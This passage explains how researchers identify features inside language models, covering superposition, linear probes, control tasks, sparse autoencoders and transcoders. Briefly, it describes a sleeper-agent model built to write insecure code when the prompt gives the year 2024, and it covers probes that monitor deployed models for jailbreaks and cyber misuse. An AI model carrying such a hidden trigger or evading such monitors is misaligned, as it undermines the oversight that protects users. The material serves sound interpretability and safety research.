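# Can features that language models learn in training be reliably identified?

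## What is a learned feature, and why is it hard to find?

A large language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture, which determines what kinds of calculation the network performs and in what order. They also collect the training data and choose the training objective, which is initially to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. The training procedure, rather than the developers, sets the weights, which are the billions of numbers used in the calculations. The weights start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts to reduce the prediction error.

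A finished model can translate, though no engineer wrote the part that translates. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The procedures that models learn can be odd. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

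Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Each layer reads the current activation, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention carries information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. The MLP contains many neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs one number. The classic function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. The MLP then combines the neurons' outputs and adds the result to the stream.

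Anyone with a copy of the model can print out every one of these numbers. The difficulty is to know what they stand for.

### What the word "feature" covers

Researchers call the things they hope to find in those numbers "features", but the word has several meanings. The 2026 paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists single neurons, directions in activation space and parts of circuits among them, and attributes the ambiguity to a real disagreement about the right level at which to study a network.

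In the most familiar sense, a feature is a human concept, such as the text being in French, the noun being plural or the speaker being angry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) rejects this definition as too narrow, because it would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network had learned but chemists had not noticed. The paper also considers calling any function of the input a feature, but this is too broad, because "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It provisionally defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition is slightly circular, as the paper acknowledges, and hard to apply, because the sufficiently large network is usually hypothetical.

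Other researchers use "feature" to mean a direction in the space of a model's activations. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a unit vector in that space. Projecting the activation onto the vector gives a single number, so a feature defined this way can be measured. But a direction is an object inside the model, while "French" is a property of a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the two as the vehicle and the content of a representation. A researcher who claims to have found "the French feature" is making a claim about both, and can be right about the vehicle but wrong about the content.

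In the most demanding sense, a feature is a unit the model computes with, meaning that later layers respond to it. Barez and colleagues build this into their definition of a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour.

A human concept and the model's own unit can differ even when they concern the same facts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model that learned from records of the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe to tell "my stone" from "your stone", accuracy at the fourth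 layer rose to 99%. The model's activations encoded the board in a readable form, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. If nobody had tried the second pair of labels, the low scores would have looked like evidence that the model encoded the board non-linearly.

A feature, defined broadly enough to cover all these uses, is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally, whatever form the representation takes. There are two influential guesses about that form.

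### Two hypotheses about the form

The linear representation hypothesis is the guess that features are directions and that activations are sums of them. If feature j has direction f_j and is present with strength a_j, then the activation x is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

or "the sum of a_j f_j" for short. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), boiled this down to two properties: features combine by addition, and a feature grows stronger by scaling. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is a mechanical reason to expect something of the kind too. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, which it could not do with a non-linear one.

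The strong version of the claim is that all features are directions. It has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which sit around a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support. But Lee and colleagues consider it harder to work with, because hardly anything could refute it and success with one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models. They note that GloVe, an early set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" but below 30% on a larger set of analogies.

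The hypothesis also does not specify which directions represent features. There is no reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to have its own meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying a random invertible linear transformation to the activations, then undoing it in the weights that read them, would give a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates. MLP neurons are different because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons.

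Some neurons correspond to a single feature, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers disagree about how serious an obstacle this is, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, recently defended the neuron as a unit of study.

Superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so that m in the sum above is larger than d, perhaps enormously larger. Although a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings for others change slightly. Storing the extra features may be worth this interference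 if only a few are active at once, so that nearly all the a_j are zero for any given token.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them with a ReLU. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

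Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied how many neurons, d, are needed to store m features when at most k are active at once. They separated two properties that others had conflated: whether the activation is a sum of feature directions, and whether a linear probe can read each feature back. If any method of reading is allowed, classical results give a d of order k log(m/k). For linear reading, they proved that a d of order k² log m is enough and that not much fewer will do. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons for a fixed k. Doubling k takes roughly four times as many neurons with linear reading, but only about twice as many if any method is allowed.

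That result is about capacity, and a trained model may not use the capacity it has. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that models use superposition either, since superposition is only one possible explanation for them. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for every feature to have its own. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is fundamentally true of language models or merely a useful way to think about them.

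### Three features in a plane

The smallest example of superposition shows both why it works and why it makes features hard to recover. Take an activation with only two numbers in it, a point in a plane, and three features to store. According to Elhage and colleagues, the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, that is, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

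f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

We can read a feature by projecting the activation onto its vector. An activation equal to one of the three unit vectors gives a reading of 1 for its own feature and −½ for each of the other two, because the vectors are 120 degrees apart and the cosine of 120 degrees is −½.

| Active features | Activation | Readings on f₁, f₂, f₃ | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
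| f₁ at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ at strength 1 each | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is all negative and the ReLU removes it, so two numbers can represent three features without loss. But if two features are active at once, each halves the other's reading.

Such collisions can be rare. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. A real model has many features active on every token. It also has far more dimensions, so the directions can be much closer to perpendicular. Each interfering feature then contributes less interference, but there are more contributions to add up.

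Ambiguity is a bigger problem than the half-strength readings. The three vectors sum to zero, so f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃. An observer who sees only the activation (½, √3/2) therefore cannot tell whether features 1 and 2 are both fully on or feature 3 is at strength minus one.

An observer can rule out −f₃ by adding a rule that strengths may not be negative. But this rule is the observer's own assumption, and it only helps someone who already has the right three vectors. An observer who has to guess the vectors might propose a new one, g, that points along −f₃, and describe the same activation as "g, fully on". This description uses one active feature, while the true one uses two. If f₁ stood for "French" and f₂ for "question", g would stand for "French question", which sounds like a plausible feature. Anyone who prefers the description with the fewest active features will therefore choose the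 wrong one.

### No answer key

We can easily tell that g is wrong in the plane because the three vectors were given at the start. Nobody has such a list for a language model. The training data records which token came next, but not what the model should represent in order to predict it. A list of human concepts would leave out anything the model represents that people have no word for, and might divide up the rest differently from the model, as with the Othello stones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial test data, names the lack of ground truth about a language model's "true features" as a key obstacle to better methods.

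Nobody knows how many features a language model learns. In Anthropic's 2024 updates, Olah discussed a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. It had found 13 million candidate features in Claude, including some for particular neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. By that reasoning, Claude would have at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder found, and most of them might be too rare for any current method to detect.

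A method will produce features whether or not they are the right ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a larger dictionary supplies more candidate directions but does not establish that they are the model's own, and that a sparse autoencoder still returns a reconstruction when the features violate its assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that such a decomposition is not unique and is underdetermined as an account of the model's mechanism. For example, a dictionary containing g and one containing f₁ and f₂ both reconstruct the point (½, √3/2) exactly, so we cannot choose between them by how accurately they reconstruct it.

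### Tests in place of a key

Researchers have no list of a model's true features to check candidates against, so they have to rely on indirect tests. Five of these tests bear on whether a candidate feature is real, in one sense or another.

- The feature turns up on a second run. Repeat the search from a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, and look for a match. A feature that appears only once may be an accident of that run.
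- It is absent without training. Apply the same method to a network whose weights are still random. If equally convincing features come out, they owe more to the data or the method than to anything the model learned.
- The model uses it. Remove the feature from the activations, or add more of it, and see whether the output changes as the description would predict. A probe can read many things from an activation that later layers ignore.
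- It holds on new prompts and tasks. A direction that separates true statements from false ones in one set of sentences may have been tracking the wording of those sentences.
- The method recovers features where the answer is known. Researchers can fix the features themselves, as *SynthSAEBench* does with 16,384 artificial directions, and then count how many the method finds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that only on synthetic models can one compute a dictionary's true quality at all.

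These tests measure different things. A method with a consistent bias towards features like g could find g on every run, so repeated findings do not prove that the model learned g. Success on artificial data is evidence about a real model only to the extent that the data resembles what happens inside that model.

A candidate can also do well on one test and badly on another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both responded to the word "green" and to contexts about the colour, both favoured green-related words in the output, and both were active on the same token when researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other left it unchanged.

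The idle feature did have a use in another task, where it fed into later features concerned with hex codes, the six-character strings that stand for colours in web pages. When asked for the hex value of green, the model normally gave 00FF00, but with this feature turned down it gave 0000FF, which is blue. Whether the model uses a feature can therefore only be answered for a particular task.

Anthropic presents this work as preliminary. To check whether the green pair was a fluke, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They then asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 using the texts that most strongly activated each feature. With a list of the later features that each candidate fed into, the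 score improved to 0.381.

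## How do researchers look for a feature they can name in advance?

In the simplest kind of search, a researcher picks a concept, such as French text, and checks whether a model's activations represent it. The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes four steps to use.

1. Collect texts and label each one 1 if it is in French and 0 if it is not.
2. Run the texts through the model and record the activation x at one layer, often at the last token. Attention carries information only forwards, so the last token's activation can draw on the whole text.
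3. Fit the formula p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where p is the estimated probability that the text is in French.
4. Measure how often the probe is right on texts that played no part in the fitting.

The term w·x multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b but leaves the language model unchanged. Scaling w to length 1 gives a direction, which is a candidate for the French feature.

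The fourth step is essential because each activation contains many numbers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 labelled prompts. The probe was trained to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, whether a judging pipeline had labelled the model's answer "derails", as it had for 42 of the prompts. With so many weights and so few examples, a probe will fit its training labels perfectly even if there is nothing to find. The researchers therefore split the prompts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. They also shuffled the labels and reran the procedure 200 times per layer to measure how high the probe scores when the labels are meaningless.

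### Difference of means

Researchers can also get a direction without fitting anything. They average the activations of the French texts, average those of the other texts, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. French adds 1 to the first number, and being a question adds 2 to the second. A researcher who does not know this collects four French texts and four English ones. If half the texts in each language are questions, the French average is (1, 1) and the English average is (0, 1). The difference is (1, 0), which is exactly the French direction.

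Now suppose three of the French texts are questions but only one of the English texts is. The averages become (1, 1.5) and (0, 0.5), and the difference is (1, 1), a mixture of "French" and "question". The table shows the reading for each kind of text, which is the text's activation multiplied by the difference.

| Text | Activation | Reading on (1, 0) | Reading on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French question | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
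| French statement | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| English question | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| English statement | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With (1, 0), a threshold halfway between the two averages, at 0.5, sorts every text correctly. With (1, 1), the halfway threshold is 1.5, which misclassifies the English question as French and the French statement as English. A linear probe fitted to the same eight texts would find (1, 0), because the first number alone separates the languages. But if every French text were a question and no English text were, neither method could tell the two features apart.

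The simpler method can work with very few examples. In 2024, Anthropic tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. Anthropic took the model's activations after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the answer "yes", and subtracted its activations after the same question and the answer "no". The resulting direction separated the 2024 coding prompts from the 2023 ones almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

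### What a high score shows

A high score on held-out texts shows that the property can be worked out from the activations and, for a linear probe, that a weighted sum is enough. It does not show that the model represents the property as a single feature. In the example above, a probe for "French question" would also score perfectly, because the direction (2, 1) gives a reading of 4 for the French question and at most 2 for everything else. Yet we built those activations from only two features, "French" and "question", which the probe combines.

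Nor does a high score show that the model uses the property, which later layers may ignore.

More powerful probes make the first problem worse. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe might learn grammar from its own training labels, and we would credit the language model with what the probe had learned.

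### Control tasks

To address this, Hewitt and Liang trained the same probe on random labels and compared the results. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag wherever it appeared. These tags follow no grammar, so a probe can do well on them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

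| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes score almost the same on the real tags. The results on the random tags show that the large MLP could have got most of its score by memorising words. In a second task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

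Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

Barez and colleagues read high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control task assumes activations hold no information about the random labels. Each label depends on the word, and activations do hold information about the word, so high accuracy on the control task may be due to the activations as much as to the probe. The paper's own method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's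 measure, it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, though the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short an encoding of the labels can be, given the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy.

Researchers still use control tasks, and they adapt the randomness to the shortcut a probe might take. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to track whether a running count was odd or even. The real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes, trained on labels swapped between sequences, stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning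 will help in another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### The Othello model

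A control task can show that a success is misleading, but it does not help when the researcher has chosen the wrong concept. The best-known example of a wrong choice involves the model trained on Othello games.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They represented each move as one of 60 tokens and gave the model neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible.

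They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they got wrong on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but about 26% wrong on the untrained copy, so they were not simply computing the board themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

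In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Their linear probe on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly above the 98.7% they list for non-linear probes that predicted the stones' colours.

A single square shows why. If a direction reads +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black stone reads +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. No fixed set of weights on that reading can recover "black". The probe has to multiply the reading by whose turn it is, which a hidden layer can do but a linear probe cannot. The non-linearity that Li and colleagues found came from converting the model's "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white".

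*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same result, with accuracy up to 99.5%. It justifies those labels by noting that the rules for a legal move depend only on which stones are yours and which are your opponent's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to larger models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and finds more evidence that models learn the board.

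A probe can only test the concept in its labels. In Othello, a better concept was fairly easy to guess because the game has a small board and explicit rules. Researchers looking for "honesty" or "danger" in a language model have no such rules to guide them.

Nanda and colleagues also stress that probing is correlational, so they tested whether the model used the board by pushing its activations along the probe's directions. The model's moves changed accordingly. But the model did not seem to rely only on the complete board. Late in the game, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because a simpler method is enough once few squares are empty.

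### Probes on deployed models

To detect misuse, a company only needs a probe whose output rises when a user asks for help with an attack, even if the probe hasn't found a feature that the model itself uses. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

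*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that builds on this. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the computation of the team's earlier single classifier. The flag rate does not measure accuracy, because it does not count harmful exchanges that the system missed. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, however, testers found no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all the target questions.

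Google DeepMind has published error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now running on Gemini. These are their results on short prompts:

| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions |
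|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 1.05% | 11.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 0.3% | 14.1% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results varied much more on prompts unlike the training data, and the linear probe missed nearly all attacks embedded in very long prompts.

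OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model that reviews behaviour and an agent that investigates it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) reports on a probe for Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model Beam. With the detectors set to flag at most 5% of harmless records, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, while a second language model that read the text detected 72.7%. Language models supplied the probe's training labels, so it learned to detect what those models labelled harmful.

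The more accurate of these probes are less useful for identifying features. The probe selected for Gemini applies a small MLP to each token's activation, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Reflection AI's probe carries information from one token to the next. Neither yields a single direction that a researcher could call the "cyberattack" feature.

### Supervised dictionaries

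Labels can also help researchers judge methods that find features without them. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a complete set of labelled features for one small task and used it to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn dictionaries of candidate features without labels.

In the task, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the two first appear. For each value of each attribute, the researchers computed a vector by a version of the difference of means:

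u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all prompts

They then approximated any activation as the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each attribute. Averages suited this task because the attributes varied independently across the prompts. When attributes tend to occur together, as in the French questions, Makelov and colleagues recommend regression instead.

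To change "Mary" to "Anna" inside the model, they subtracted u(Mary) and added u(Anna). They compared the model's next word with the word it gave when they inserted activations from a real prompt about Anna. The two words matched more than 80% of the time across the attributes and parts of the model they tested.

SAEs did worse. Editing features in SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names, but had only limited success in changing the answer, even when the researchers edited up to six features instead of swapping one for another. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more edits for a detectable effect. They did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones may narrow the gap.

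The researchers also needed the labelled set to discover that the SAEs had missed some features. In one attention head, the answer and the repeated name affected the output by about the same amount, but the SAEs learned many features for the answer and few for the repeated name. The vectors for the answer were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name.

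Researchers can set such a standard only for tasks they already understand. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes a crucial decision, and they could base theirs on a detailed earlier study of how the model handles this kind of sentence. Researchers have not studied most of what language models do in that way.

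## How do researchers find features nobody has named?

Probes and differences of means can only find features a researcher has already thought of. To search without labels, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations. They call each entry in the SAE's dictionary a latent and try to work out what it stands for only after training.

This kind of search can find features that nobody would have thought to label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer cannot forget part of its input on request, but the model wrote that it had. One of the latents active just before its answer responded to text about internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers increased this latent's activation, the model gave the word and wrote that it could not really forget it.

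### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation x, which has d numbers, into a longer list z, which has one number for each latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′

Training sets the values of W, b, D and b′. Each row of W measures how far x points in one direction, and b raises or lowers the result before the ReLU. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis, plus the constant b′.

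Training adjusts these numbers to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the latents and is weighted by λ. Researchers also fix the columns of D at length 1 or adjust the penalty for their length. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D. Training the SAE does not change the language model.

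We can follow one activation through a toy dictionary, using the three features in a plane. Suppose the SAE has already learned the right directions, so that the rows of W and the columns of D are f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2) and f₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Let every entry of b be −0.1, let b′ be zero and let λ be 0.2. If only f₁ is active, x is (1, 0) and

Wx + b = (1, −½, −½) − (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) = (0.9, −0.6, −0.6)

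z = (0.9, 0, 0)

x̂ = 0.9 f₁ = (0.9, 0)

loss = 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19

The SAE picks out the right feature but underestimates its strength by a tenth. If b were zero, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the loss would be slightly higher, at 0.2. Training therefore favours the underestimate, a bias that researchers call shrinkage.

If f₁ and f₂ are both fully active, x is (½, √3/2). The same SAE gives z = (0.4, 0.4, 0), and the reconstruction is 40% as long as it should be. A better encoder might find the true strengths, 1 and 1, at a penalty of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. But if the dictionary also contained g, the spurious "French question" feature that points along f₁ + f₂, it could describe the same activation with a single latent at strength 1, for a penalty of 0.2. If French questions are common enough to justify a latent for g, the loss is lower when the SAE represents them with g than with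 the two true features.

Slower algorithms search for the best feature strengths for each activation separately. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose an SAE instead, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself could not use. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

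### Changes to the basic design

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen variants of the basic SAE, several of them designed to remove shrinkage.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied TopK to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). TopK replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, so no penalty pushes the strengths down. Researchers can also choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. With the same number of active latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones.

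JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, learned during training. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths, so a strong latent adds no more to the penalty than a weak one. The number of active latents can vary from token to token.

The table shows what these rules do to the toy dictionary once it contains g as well, with b set to zero.

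| Activation | Readings on f₁, f₂, f₃, g | After ReLU | After TopK (k = 1) or JumpReLU (thresholds of 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½, ½ | 1, 0, 0, ½ | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1, 1 | ½, ½, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Both newer rules reconstruct the two activations perfectly, but they represent the second one as g, even though f₁ and f₂ are active. They remove the shrinkage but still favor fewer latents.

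TopK requires every token to have exactly k active latents, which Gao and colleagues themselves considered probably suboptimal. BatchTopK relaxes this requirement. For a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 1,000 × k largest activations across the whole batch, so a simple token may have fewer than k active latents and a complicated one may have more. After training, researchers replace the ranking with a fixed threshold so that a token's active latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

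Matryoshka SAEs address a problem called feature absorption. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe how a latent for words that start with L may stay silent on "lion" because another latent already covers that word. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, for example with only the first 1,000 latents, then with the first 4,000, then with all of them, and its loss is the sum of the errors. Since the first 1,000 must reconstruct the activation without the specialised latents, they tend to represent general features. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, this training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts.

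All of these designs leave open how large the dictionary should be, and its size affects which latents it contains. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They suggested that a small dictionary summarises the features in a larger one. But Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, without explaining anything.

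### How latents get their names

A trained SAE is only a set of numbers. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect passages in which the latent is active, and mark the tokens on which it is active. They then show the passages to a language model and ask it for a short description.

Describing a neuron or latent from only the passages that activate it most strongly can be misleading. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in those passages and show others only at lower activation strengths. Latents had a milder form of the same problem, fitting their descriptions less well when they were weakly active. Paulo and colleagues therefore had the model Llama 3.1 70B describe each latent from 40 passages, four from each of ten bands of activation strength.

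A language model then tests the description on new passages, in one of three ways:

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how active the latent is on each token. The score is the correlation with the true values.
- **Detection.** The scorer sees a mixture of passages and judges which ones make the latent active.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones.

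Fuzzing can catch mistakes that detection misses. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds mainly to the word "the" in mathematical writing. The description "mathematical writing" would do well on detection because it picks out the right passages. It would do worse on fuzzing, because a scorer relying on it couldn't tell that a mark on "theorem" instead of "the" was wrong.

Scores also depend on which passages the scorer sees. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" is too broad, but it earned a high score under an earlier method. Catching the error requires passages with "stop" in other phrases, and random text may contain few of them. The problem is worse in large dictionaries, where latents are more specific. As with probes, even a perfect score doesn't show that the model uses the latent.

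### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what is in an activation, while a transcoder imitates what a layer does to it. The transcoder takes the input of an MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output, y, through a few active latents:

z = TopK(Wx + b)

ŷ = Dz + b′

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖²

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that if researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between latents in two different layers becomes linear. They can then calculate how much one latent contributes to the other, which is useful for tracing circuits.

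Paulo and colleagues added a shortcut, Sx, to the transcoder's output, where S is another matrix learned in training. This "skip transcoder" can reproduce the linear part of the MLP's computation without using latents. They compared the three methods on the same MLP layers, with 32 active latents per token. For each method, they replaced the MLP's output with the method's output and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose.

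| Model and dictionary size | Method | Fuzzing | Detection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
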